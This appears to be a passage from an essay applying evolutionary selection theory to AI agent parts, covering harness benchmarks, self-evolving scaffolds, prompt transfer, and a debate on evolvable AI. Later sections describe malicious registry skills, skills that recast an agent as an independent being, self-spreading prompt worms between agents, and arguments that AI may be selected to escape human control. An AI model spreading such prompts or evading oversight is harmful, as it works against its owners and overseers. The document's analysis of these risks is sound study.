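where μ is the overall average, α is the model's average advantage, β is the harness's average advantage, γ is whatever is special to the pair, and ε is the difference between repeated runs. On the web tasks, for example, Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.47 in Claude Code and 0.46 in OpenClaw, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.26 and 0.03. Claude Code therefore had an advantage of 0.01 with one model and 0.23 with the other. No single β can describe both, and γ takes up the difference.

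Squaring these effects and adding them up gives each one's share of the variance:

| Type of task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Questions about long patient histories | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Clinical data workflows | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Web tasks | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
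| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

The model mattered most on average, but the harness and its interaction with the model together accounted for about a quarter of the variance. Chance accounted for another 18% overall, but 40% on the data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded. This is another reason to be careful with the Moltbook results, which included no repeated agents.

On the web tasks, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.00 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and did best in Anthropic's, so parts from the same company don't always suit each other. Closed models may usually work better with their own company's parts, since *Harness-Bench* (2026) cites earlier work in which proprietary models performed best in their own companies' systems.

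Much of the harness effect came from how often the agent handed in an answer. On the calculations and the patient histories, this usually differed more between harnesses than the quality of the answers did. When Wang and colleagues switched on a check in ZeroClaw that reminds the agent if its answer file is missing, Qwen's score on the patient histories rose from 0.42 to 0.51.

They also built a small harness that let them switch off one mechanism at a time, and tested it with Qwen and GPT-OSS. One of these tests comes close to changing only the tool configuration. Instead of listing all the tools in the prompt, the harness made the model search for a tool and then call it through a general command. The models often found the right tool but called it directly by name, and the harness rejected the call. Qwen used three times as many tokens for the same score on the calculations, and its score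 on the patient histories fell by 0.14. GPT-OSS scored lower on all four types of task.

Removing the planning tool, which displays the agent's remaining steps, had no clear effect on Qwen's web score but lowered GPT-OSS's by 0.18, to about zero. How much a mechanism matters can therefore depend on the agent's weights.

These experiments cover models, scaffolds and tools but not an owner's personality and rule files, so the relative importance of SOUL.md for task performance is still unknown.

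### Why the shares differ between studies

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports nearly the opposite result from Wang and colleagues. On a set of coding tasks, the variance between harness configurations was 7.8 times the variance between models. Changing the configuration reversed the order of two models in six of nine comparisons. But the experiment used three frontier models and three configurations of one harness, and models of similar strength perform similarly, which keeps the variance between them small.

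The share of variance attributed to each part can depend heavily on which alternatives are compared. Suppose harness Y adds exactly ten points to every model's score. Two models score 50 and 52 in harness X, and therefore 60 and 62 in Y. The variance between the harnesses is 25 and the variance between the models is 1, so the harness accounts for 96% of the total. If the second model instead scores 90 in X and 100 in Y, the variance between the models becomes 400 and the harness's share falls to 6%, although it still adds ten points.

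In the medical data, whether the model or the harness mattered more depended on which models Wang and colleagues included. With all five models, the variance between harnesses on the patient histories was 0.64 times the variance between models. With only three of the models and the same tasks and harnesses, it was 1.45 times.

Better models may also depend less on their scaffolds. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected scores on a software repair benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The older model was tested with more scaffolds, which may account for some of its wider range. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) mentions earlier research in which weaker models were also more sensitive to the harness.

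Even a careful decomposition of variance can give tiny shares if it uses individual answers instead of averages, because single answers vary a great deal for reasons that average out over many tasks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analysed 60,112 outcomes, each classed as safe or unsafe. The model accounted for 1.5% of the variance, and the interaction between model and scaffold for 0.5%. These percentages are therefore not comparable with the ones for the medical agents.

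Selection depends on which alternatives owners actually use and in what proportions. An experiment gives each model equal weight, but owners use some models more than others. In the regression form of Price's equation, model A's own effect on copying is multiplied by the variance of z_A. That variance is 0.25 when half the agents run A and 0.0475 when 95% do, so the same advantage would change A's share about a fifth as much in the second case.

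### From a better score to more copies

None of these experiments measured copying. Moltbook's HEARTBEAT.md file contained instructions for agents to upvote posts they found interesting and follow agents they liked, but Wilson and colleagues don't report how many upvotes or followers their thirteen agents received. Even those figures would only show what other agents responded to, and a workspace's owner normally decides whether to clone it. Owners might also differ in whether they like Explainer's long answers.

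Task scores are a better guide, but they still leave out a step. If a part affects copying only by making the agent more successful, then

effect on copies = effect on success × extra copies per unit of success

Suppose a harness raises an agent's success rate by 12 percentage points, and each extra point leads owners to make 0.5% more copies of the harness. Owners then make about 6% more copies. If they can't notice a 12-point difference in their daily work, they make no extra copies. The harness may also make no difference to the success rate, for example if an owner only asks the agent to move calendar appointments and every harness manages that.

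Owners may select for something other than benchmark success, such as low cost. The general-purpose scaffold that Kapoor and colleagues tested was usually less accurate than the specialised ones, but it was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons, so people who cared more about cost than accuracy would copy it.

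## Whether parts work as well when moved to another agent

An owner who copies a scaffold because it is cheap may run it with a different model from the one its developers tested. If the scaffold works just as well with the new model, selection can favour it whichever weights it runs with. If its advantage disappears, its spread depends on which models it is paired with, and the pairing matters more, as it must for the combination to be a unit of selection. Programs that automatically improve scaffolds and prompts provide useful evidence, because researchers know which model each version was selected with and can then run it with others.

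### How the Darwin Gödel Machine evolves a scaffold

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that edits its own scaffold while its weights stay frozen. The first agent has only two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. The search then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one new feature.
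3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts a set of coding tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive with its score, however low. Otherwise the search discards it.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be the next parent. Good scores still lead to more offspring on the whole, so the search builds in the covariance between success and copying that Price's equation measures.

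Keeping weak agents helped. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. Two of its ancestors had scored worse than their parents. A search that always branched from the best agent reached 39.7%, and one that kept no archive reached 23.0%.

A second search used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, and the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The two searches produced improvements including an editing tool that could replace a few words without rewriting the file, and a routine that made several attempts and picked the best. Later systems choose parents differently. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by measuring the productivity of a whole clade, which is an agent and its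 descendants.

### The same scaffolds with other models

Zhang and colleagues then ran the first scaffold and the best evolved one with models they had not used for testing during that search.

| Search that produced the scaffold | Model running it | First scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 |
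| | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 |
| Polyglot, with o3-mini | o3-mini | 14.2% | 30.7% | 16.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from both searches that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support this, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more than the model used in the search. The Polyglot results offer little support, because the two Claude models gained less than a tenth as much as o3-mini. The Claude models had already solved about a third of the exercises with the first scaffold, so the evolved scaffold may mostly have corrected weaknesses in o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share.

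The SWE-bench scaffold also did well on Polyglot, scoring 28.9% against the 14.2% that o3-mini scored with the first scaffold. Given that baseline, a scaffold selected with Claude on different tasks apparently helped o3-mini almost as much as the Polyglot scaffold, which was selected for o3-mini. The Polyglot scaffold raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. The SWE-bench scaffold kept much of its advantage wherever Zhang and colleagues tried it, while the Polyglot scaffold lost most of its advantage. This suggests that portability depends on the particular scaffold, though it is hard to conclude more from one scaffold per search.

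Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code changes in both searches. On Polyglot, it wrote a scaffold that doubled o3-mini's score but barely improved Claude's own. This fits poorly with the view that a scaffold is an extended phenotype of the weights that wrote it, because the scaffold mainly helped the model used to test it.

A more recent search found gains that carried over to several companies' models. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a harness that had a single shell tool and ran ten rounds of edits with GPT-5.4. The success rate on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. Without further changes, the edited harness then added 5.1 to 10.1 points for models from the Qwen, Gemini and DeepSeek families, and the models with the most room to improve gained the most.

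Yet the same paper says that a harness tuned for one model often does worse with another and needs adapting. Both claims can be true because a harness can beat the bare starting version on a new model and still lose to a harness tuned for that model. Transfer tests like these usually compare a harness only with the starting version, but how widely it spreads among owners depends on how it compares with the other harnesses they could use.

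Lin and colleagues also put individual parts of the evolved harness into the starting version. The new tools, long-term memory and middleware (code that controls context and execution) each improved the score alone, but the new system prompt lowered it. The effects of the parts didn't simply add up. On the hardest tasks, the starting harness with only the new memory added beat OpenAI's Codex, which scored 56.7%, while the full evolved harness, which had the same memory, scored 53.3%. A component can therefore become less useful when moved to another scaffold, even if the weights stay the same.

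### Lucky scores

A search that keeps the highest-scoring of many harnesses will keep some that were lucky. A harness that solves a task half the time will succeed three times out of three in one test out of eight. This will happen often in a search that tries dozens of edits, and a harness that scored well only by luck will then seem to lose its advantage when someone moves it to another agent.

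*DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by making it easier for a variant to enter the archive than to become a parent. DarwinX evolves the harness of Salesforce's agent Monet. In the search on Terminal-Bench 2.1, each new variant first attempts a changing subset of the tasks three times. The search adds up the changes in its success rate on each task relative to its parent. If the variant solves one task 60 points more often and another 20 points less often, its net gain is 40 points and its total loss is 20. It can enter the archive if the net gain is positive and the loss is below a set limit. Before it can become a parent, it has to attempt the full suite five times, and the search also rechecks tasks that its ancestors could solve. On the task above, the chance of succeeding by luck in all eight attempts, three at the first stage and five at the second, is 1 in 256.

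With GPT-5.5, the evolved harness raised Monet's score from 75.5% to 83.2%. Zhang, Dai and colleagues cite measurements in which repeated runs of the same agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. If Polyglot scores vary about as much, the gains of just over one point for the two Claude models in the earlier experiment could be due to chance.

Repeated testing guards against lucky results, but it doesn't prevent the harness from fitting the practice tasks too closely. In a DarwinX search on another set of command-line tasks, TerminalWorld, the score on the practice tasks rose from 50.5% to 100%. On 41 new tasks, the evolved harness solved 28 and the original solved 25, but another version that predated the TerminalWorld search also solved 28.

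The researchers claim in the abstract that the evolved abilities survive a change of base model, but the evidence is weak. They took the harness selected with GPT-5.5 and ran it with Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 84.2% of the 500 problems, compared with 80.8% for a different harness. Both the model and the tasks had changed, and there is no score for the original Monet under the same conditions, so the result does not show how much of the advantage gained through selection remained. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that they have not yet measured the loss from a model swap.

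DarwinX can also merge edits from different branches of its archive, which amounts to moving parts between scaffolds. On the new TerminalWorld tasks, the merged harness solved 28, while four specialised variants solved between 24 and 27. But in a search on web-browsing tasks, DarwinX tried merges repeatedly and rejected every one.

### Prompts tuned for one model

Some of the prompt experiments include more complete exchanges. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes prompts made from the reasoning of four models. Each model then tried its own prompt and the other three models' prompts on problems not used to make the prompts.

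| Task | Average gain with the model's own prompt | Average gain with another model's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a program's errors | 6.0 points | 4.4 points |
| Writing programs (LiveCodeBench) | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Predicting a program's input | 3.5 | −0.7 |
| Predicting a program's output | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| All evaluations | 3.5 | 1.3 |

On average, then, 1.3 points of the gain carried over to other models and 2.2 did not. The problems were new, so memorised answers can't explain the difference.

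The value of such a prompt depends on how common its original model is. If a share h of agents run that model, the average gain across all agents is 1.3 + 2.2h. A general prompt that adds 2.0 points with every model would do better overall whenever h is below about 32%. For predicting inputs, the average gain is −0.7 + 4.2h, so the tuned prompt is worse than the baseline unless more than a sixth of agents run its original model. The same text could spread in one population and disappear in another. (This assumes that owners copy whatever scores best and that the other models all respond alike.)

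Models often respond differently to the same prompt. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, used six search methods to improve a one-sentence instruction for solving chess puzzles. They then tested the best prompts from seven models on other models, in 49 pairings. Accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

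The best prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had the largest gain on its own model, but it made five of the seven other models worse. The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13, a system that picks from a list of legal moves and doesn't write text, helped all seven. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.49% to 17.59%, a larger gain than any search run on DeepSeek itself achieved on average. Ranking prompts only by their gains on their original models would therefore have put the less portable prompt first. These gains are probably slightly overstated, because Lesort and colleagues chose each prompt by its score on the test puzzles.

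Other studies differ on how much usually carries over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved system prompts among eleven models, and accuracy fell by an average of 1.4% relative to each model's baseline. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts found by search usually still helped after a move, though less than on the original model, and a few did worse than the prompt the search started from.

*Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026), however, found that prompts evolved on Qwen3-8B kept a meaningful gain in most tests with other models. The paper attributes this to the prompts describing the task rather than exploiting one model's quirks. That may explain some of the disagreement, since a rule about the task can help any model that didn't already follow it, while a correction for one model's habit may be useless or harmful in another.

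The owner of a persona file such as SOUL.md may care more about whether the agent still behaves the same way than about its score. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) moved an agent's stored identity among three models, GLM, Gemma and DeepSeek, and measured compliance after attempts to pressure the agent. After a move to Gemma, the agent behaved more like the agent it came from, but after a move to GLM, it behaved more like GLM without the identity. The differences were small, at most 3.3 points between any two models, but as in the chess results, the outcome depended on the receiving model.

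### Models that may have adapted to a scaffold

Weights can also adapt to a scaffold. If a company trains a model inside one harness and rewards it for finishing tasks there, the model may learn the names and formats of that harness's tools. Such training might explain the direct tool calls that a harness rejected in the medical experiments by Wang and colleagues, but the researchers did not trace the cause.

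If this kind of training has a large effect, models should usually do better in their maker's harness than in a neutral one. The comparisons in *DarwinX* include Terminus-2, a harness that no model company built for its own models.

| Tasks | Model | Maker's harness | Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPT-5.5 | 83.1% (Codex) | 78.0% |
| TerminalWorld, new tasks | GPT-5.5 | 51.2% (Codex) | 61.0% |
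| TerminalWorld, new tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.9% (Claude Code) | 58.5% |

GPT-5.5 did better in its maker's harness on one set of tasks and worse on the other. On TerminalWorld, the gap between harnesses was four tasks for GPT-5.5 and three for Opus, with one attempt at each task, so the differences may be due to chance.

Even a consistent lead for the maker's harness could mean either that the weights had adapted to it or that it was a better harness for any model. Running GPT-5.5 in Claude Code and Opus in Codex would help to separate these explanations. When Wang and colleagues swapped harnesses in this way with open-weight models, the maker's harness was not always the best. GPT-6 Astra's much higher ARC-AGI-3 score in the adapter doesn't settle the question either, because the adapter also preserved reasoning that the Standard harness discarded.

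An outside harness can also catch up with the one built by the model's maker. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the version of Monet that DarwinX evolved scored 83.2% with GPT-5.5, almost the same as Codex, and used a lower reasoning setting. Selection on the harness alone was enough to offset any advantage Codex had on this benchmark from its connection with the model.

Some systems now train the model as well as evolving the harness. Zhang, Dai and colleagues, who report on one of these, HarnessX, expect that when a model learns a behaviour, the harness edit that used to supply it will become unnecessary. Something similar seems to have happened to the short corrections in Anthropic's chat prompt, which disappeared when a new model no longer needed them. Removing such an edit would make the harness worse for the older model, so training can leave the harness better suited to the new model than to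 the old one, even though the new model depends on it less.

### The comparison with mitochondria and nuclei

Mitochondria and the nucleus have had a very long time to adapt to each other, and respiration needs proteins encoded by both genomes. To test how well a particular pair fits, biologists can exchange mitochondria between two lineages. Call the nuclei N₁ and N₂ and their usual mitochondria M₁ and M₂. If each combination's success is written as a number, the strength of the fit is

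(N₁M₁ + N₂M₂) − (N₁M₂ + N₂M₁)

This is zero if each genome contributes the same amount whatever its partner, and positive if the original pairs do better than the hybrids.

The hybrid worms that Phillips and colleagues describe came from an exchange of this kind. Most of the harm done by the mitochondrial DNA moved with the mitochondria into cells with a different nucleus. Male sterility in plants is a better example of fit between parts. Some mitochondria block pollen, and the nucleus evolved a restorer gene in response. If a cross puts these mitochondria with a nucleus from a lineage that never had the gene, they block pollen again.

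The same formula works for the software-engineering prompts. With two models, their average gains would give (3.5 + 3.5) − (1.3 + 1.3) = 4.4 points, so by this measure the prompts fit their models. However, the searches for better prompts held the weights fixed, as did those by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, Lin and colleagues and the DarwinX team. These searches can show that a prompt or scaffold has adapted to a model, but the model could not adapt in return.

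The evidence so far suggests that part of the benefit of a scaffold or prompt carries over to other agents and part depends on the original model. In several tests, scaffolds kept substantial gains when used with new models, though the Polyglot scaffold is the clearest exception. Prompts seem to transfer less reliably. In the software-engineering study, more than half of the average gain appeared only with the original model. None of this is evidence that the parts have adapted to each other, as mitochondria and nuclei have.

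An experiment could test whether weights and scaffolds become fitted to each other by starting two groups of agents with the same weights and scaffold. In each group, researchers would alternate between training the weights and evolving the scaffold, holding one fixed while changing the other, as Zhang, Dai and colleagues suggest for systems that change both. They would then swap the scaffolds between the groups. If both models did worse after the swap, running each group's final scaffold with the original weights would help to show how much of the fit had come from training.

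## Whether human choice leaves anything for natural selection to explain

In the experiments with evolved scaffolds and prompts, people chose the practice tasks, wrote the rule for picking parents and decided when to stop. Outside the laboratory, too, someone usually has a reason for changing part of an agent. For example, Anthropic dropped some corrections from its chat prompt because a new model no longer needed them. If reasons like this explain every change, there may be no point in asking which part natural selection favours.

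### Agents as domesticated animals

*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, makes the best case for treating human choice as the main explanation. It responds to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2023 that competition would make AI systems selfish through natural selection. Hendrycks relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: variation, heredity and differential reproduction. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet these conditions, but they point out that the breeding of cocker spaniels does too, and nobody expects it to make the dogs selfish.

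Boudry and Friederich prefer to ask how Darwinian a process is. Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian space" places populations along several dimensions, such as how faithfully traits are copied and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Boudry and Friederich also consider whether traits pass mainly from parent to offspring, and whether change comes in small steps or large redesigns. They give most weight to how far intelligent agents direct the process. Engineers can design the variants, choose among them, or both. The choosing matters more, because breeders who wait for chance mutations still decide what sort of animal they end up with.

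Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. People often kill dogs that attack humans, or stop them from breeding, so selection favours docility. House cats mostly choose their own mates, so they are only partly domesticated. By this standard, AI systems are domesticated as long as people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. Domesticated systems are not necessarily safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight and could select AI weapons for lethality.

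The argument that human choice leaves nothing for natural selection to explain is strongest for parts that one company controls. Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 has a section on song lyrics, and a lawsuit probably explains that section better than the number of times it was copied. The company can also redesign several parts together. A developer who finds that a prompt and a model work badly together can change either one before the next release, whereas a plant gene that restores pollen has to arise by mutation and then spread.

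When human preferences explain why something is copied, calling it a selfish replicator adds little. Boudry and Friederich call it misleading, though not strictly wrong, to say that spaniel genes manipulate breeders by producing floppy ears, because the breeders' taste already explains the ears. Likewise, if people share a SOUL.md because it makes agents pleasant, their liking for pleasant agents explains why the file is copied, even though it is an active replicator (its content affects how often it is copied).

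### What people don't know about their choices

A person's reasons explain the spread of a part only if the person knew what the part did. Lin and colleagues evolved a harness that improved as a whole, but its new system prompt lowered the score when they tested it alone. Anyone who copies that harness for its score also copies the prompt.

Boudry and Friederich accept that engineers understand modern AI systems poorly, and compare these engineers to breeders before genetics. Those breeders knew that traits were inherited but not how. When they selected potatoes for other traits, the new varieties sometimes turned out poisonous because a dormant gene had become active again.

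Charles Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder aims at a particular result, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like and change the breed without planning to. Many owners of agents probably select unconsciously. If an owner deletes an agent because it is irritating, the cause may be the model, the persona or a skill that sends too many reminders, so human choice does not remove the problem of hitchhiking.

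The parts also differ in how Darwinian they are.

| Part | Where new versions come from | Who decides which versions persist | Does it pass between unrelated agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chat prompt | Staff edits, often for known reasons | The same company | No |
| Scaffold in an automated search | A model's edits | Researchers, through the tests they choose | Sometimes, when a search merges branches |
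| Skill in a public registry | Many authors, often by editing existing skills | Owners, who may never read the code | Yes |
| Notes an agent condenses by itself | The model | Possibly nobody, until someone reads them | Only if someone copies them |

One OpenClaw agent can contain a skill from a registry, notes that nobody has read, and a model that a company tested for months. With such a mixture, it is too coarse to ask whether the whole agent is domesticated.

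### Copying by people and control by people

A part can be a replicator even if people make the copies, though the domestication view can suggest otherwise. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* accepts that natural selection acts on any replicating system in which heritable variants differ in their potential to replicate. This doesn't depend on what does the copying; enzymes copy genes, for example. The same essay comes close to the opposite view when it claims that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate without human help. That may be true of succeeding humans, but natural selection doesn't require it.

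Rainey similarly argues that circumstances outside the evolving entities can create heritable differences in fitness. The mixtures of red and green bacteria responded to selection even though people moved the cells by hand. A persona file that only people copy can be a replicator in the same way.

Control over which copies persist does, however, limit conflict between parts. A company that releases its own prompt, scaffold and weights together can reject a change that would help one of them spread at the expense of the others. Nobody has that power over a whole OpenClaw agent. The provider controls the weights, an author controls a skill, a registry decides which skills to display first, and the owner decides what to install. All of them may choose carefully and still produce an agent that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that market competition can have results that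 no participant intended, though they doubt that selfish AI will be one of them.

People can stop a harmful part from spreading without perfect control because the part, like a harmful plasmid, declines once its losses exceed its gains. Suppose a rare skill wastes agent owners' money, and each month it gains 25 new installations for every 100 agents that have it. The skill declines if, at the end of each month, owners remove it from more than 20% of the agents that then have it.

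Now suppose there are two versions, one easier to notice than the other. Owners remove the more noticeable version from 30% of agents a month, but the less noticeable one from only 10%. After a year, the more noticeable version has fallen to about a fifth of its original number, and the other has roughly quadrupled. If new versions descend from the survivors, versions that are hard to notice will become more common.

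### Breeders, ecosystems and the exchange in *PNAS*

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry argue that imperfect control of reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help AI escape that control, as antibiotics select for resistance. They consider this effect a central danger of evolvable AI.

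The abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* distinguishes two kinds of scenario. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. An example of the second is Tierra, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody scored the programs, yet parasites evolved among them, followed by parasites of the parasites. Tierra ran inside a sandbox, so it was an ecosystem only in the sense that people did not set the criteria.

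In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry equates the first scenario with domestication and the second with "going feral", in which animals escape and breed without human control. Both sides think feral AI would be dangerous and would ban the release of agents that replicate by themselves. They disagree about how safe breeding is and how close AI has come to going feral.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that the comparison with farm animals is too comforting. Breeders selected for things like coat colour and milk, which don't affect people's ability to control an animal. Developers select AI for cognitive capacity, and human control depends on humans having more of it. Boudry replies that chess programs have improved for decades, far beyond any human player, without becoming harder to control.

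The more important objection for the parts of an agent is that they have no central breeder. When anyone can copy open weights and agent templates, hobbyists, competitors and ordinary users affect what spreads, and Müller and his co-authors think this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if a company selects its models for docility, a platform may later select for engagement or for getting past filters. Boudry answers that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of separate breeders, and that varied aims make all AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. If someone selects an agent for addictiveness, the harm comes from that person's wish for profit, as it does with cigarettes.

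This is a good answer to the question of whether AI systems will develop selfish drives, but it doesn't show that a part's success is good for the people who run the agent. A cigarette brand can become more common while its customers become ill, and the manufacturer's intentions don't change which brand is spreading.

The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own scaffold. Müller and his co-authors describe such systems as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests and that scores on them largely determined which agents became parents. The researchers also wrote the formula for choosing parents, which supports Boudry's point.

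*PNAS* published a condensed version of Boudry's argument in July 2026, with a response from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues from precaution that regulators should act on the worst case if informed opinion includes the collapse of society as a possible outcome. Müller and colleagues also think that testing of complex systems will have to be "phenotypic", meaning that testers observe behaviour without understanding what produces it, and that such testing could miss rare but catastrophic failures. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but say it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

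In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that breeders judged animals by their phenotypes for thousands of years, and that the precautionary principle ignores what people lose by rejecting a technology. The disagreement about deception bears more directly on units of selection. Müller and colleagues say that deceptive AI could gain leverage over people and, in time, the ability to replicate with variation. Boudry replies that a deceptive trait spreads in biology because the deception helps its genes leave copies. A deployed language model gains no copies by deceiving anyone. Boudry quotes the technologist Eric Drexler, who writes that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures—not whole systems facing survival pressures".

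Drexler's remark supports considering the agent's parts separately, but the list covers nothing after training. People keep copying prompts and skills after the weights are finished. If a misleading description persuades more people to install a skill, the deception increases the number of copies of that skill, though it may do nothing for the model that reads it. An argument that deception doesn't help weights get copied therefore doesn't automatically apply to the rest of the agent.

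### Assessing the whole agent

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter in *PNAS*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague for regulators. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" of the whole system around a model, which would check for five properties:

- It can replicate or create new instances without a person.
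- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or other parts persist and can be inherited.
- It has ways to produce variants, such as rewriting its files or merging models.
- Something selects among the variants, whether a benchmark, a market or the need to avoid removal.
- It can act on its surroundings through a browser, a command line, cloud services or similar means.

An everyday OpenClaw agent has at least four of these properties in part. Its files persist, it can edit them, its owner keeps or deletes it, and it can run commands. It doesn't normally create new agents that outlast a task unless someone asks. A checklist that counted properties would therefore flag many harmless assistants.

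Rana and Singh's proposed limits are more selective. They would prohibit agents from acquiring cloud resources autonomously or deploying themselves unsupervised. These limits would apply to eggsyntax's BobClaw if it copied itself to a rented server on its own initiative, a case that the proposal to treat model variants as genetic material could miss. (They might not apply if Alice had asked for the copy.)

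Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for prompts, memories, tool libraries, fine-tuned additions to models and deployment settings. Besides helping with safety, these records would give researchers less need to infer a skill's descent from its wording.

### Skills that harm their owners

Showing that a part evolves against the interests of the people who run agents would take evidence of three things. The part stays common or spreads, even though these people would remove it if they knew what it did. Its own contents cause this, rather than its being copied as part of a popular bundle. And its later versions descend from earlier ones, so selection can build on what worked.

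Harmful skills are the obvious place to look, and they certainly exist. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026 and confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630. The proportion was much higher on ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, after a campaign called ClawHavoc. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that investigators had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to this campaign by 5 February. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a lower Cisco count from March of over 800, roughly a fifth of the registry.

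These numbers count published skills, some of which may never have reached an agent. Downloads would normally be a better guide, but the people behind ClawHavoc inflated their download counts and ratings so that their skills would appear above legitimate ones. The number of owners who installed the skills is therefore much less certain than the number of skills published.

Most of the evidence about descent points to a few prolific attackers. Twelve accounts published the ClawHavoc skills, and one of them published 677. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, a single actor produced 54.1% of the malicious skills, using templates that imitated known brands. *MalSkillBench* (2026) traces most of its 703 malicious skills from ClawHub to a few large campaigns. Accounts that look independent may be connected, because *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found clusters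 of skills from different authors that used the same online infrastructure.

Many of these skills are copies, but they are seldom copied from one another, as plasmids are when they spread between bacteria. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 confirmed malicious skills and describes attackers republishing the same skill under new names or authors. When an attacker makes fifty skills from a template and keeps the template, the next fifty will probably come from it too. In Dawkins's terms, the template is the germ-line replicator and most of the published skills are dead ends.

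The registries deleted all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported, but this wouldn't delete a template on an attacker's computer, so the line of descent could continue. If the attacker changed the template to avoid detection, the new version would inherit most of the old one, and a person would have supplied both the variation and the selection. Boudry would call this domestication by someone with bad intentions. That description seems right, because the skill spreads for the attacker's benefit and against the owner's interests.

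A few cases involve something closer to conflict between parts. *MalSkillBench* describes two skills that rewrite the agent's prompt to present the agent as an independent being that "expands, adapts, and evolves". These skills belong to the tool configuration and change the system prompt, and the change might remain after the owner deletes the skills. But the quoted phrase is only the skills' own description. Showing that the text evolved would require finding altered versions whose differences affected how often they were copied. *MalSkillBench* regards most of the skills in its collection as familiar software supply-chain abuse in a new setting.

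### Prompts that spread from agent to agent

A self-spreading prompt is text that causes an agent to pass it on to other agents. It would resemble a plasmid more closely than a malicious skill does, because the copy in one agent would help produce the copy in the next.

Experiments have shown that such prompts can spread between agents, but not that they have spread widely among agents in ordinary use. Morris II, an early example from 2024, spread between email assistants. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes that work and other early studies as simulated or narrow in scope. It reports spread across several steps between unmodified OpenClaw agents, on a testbed built to resemble the real network of agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) also worked only in controlled research environments.

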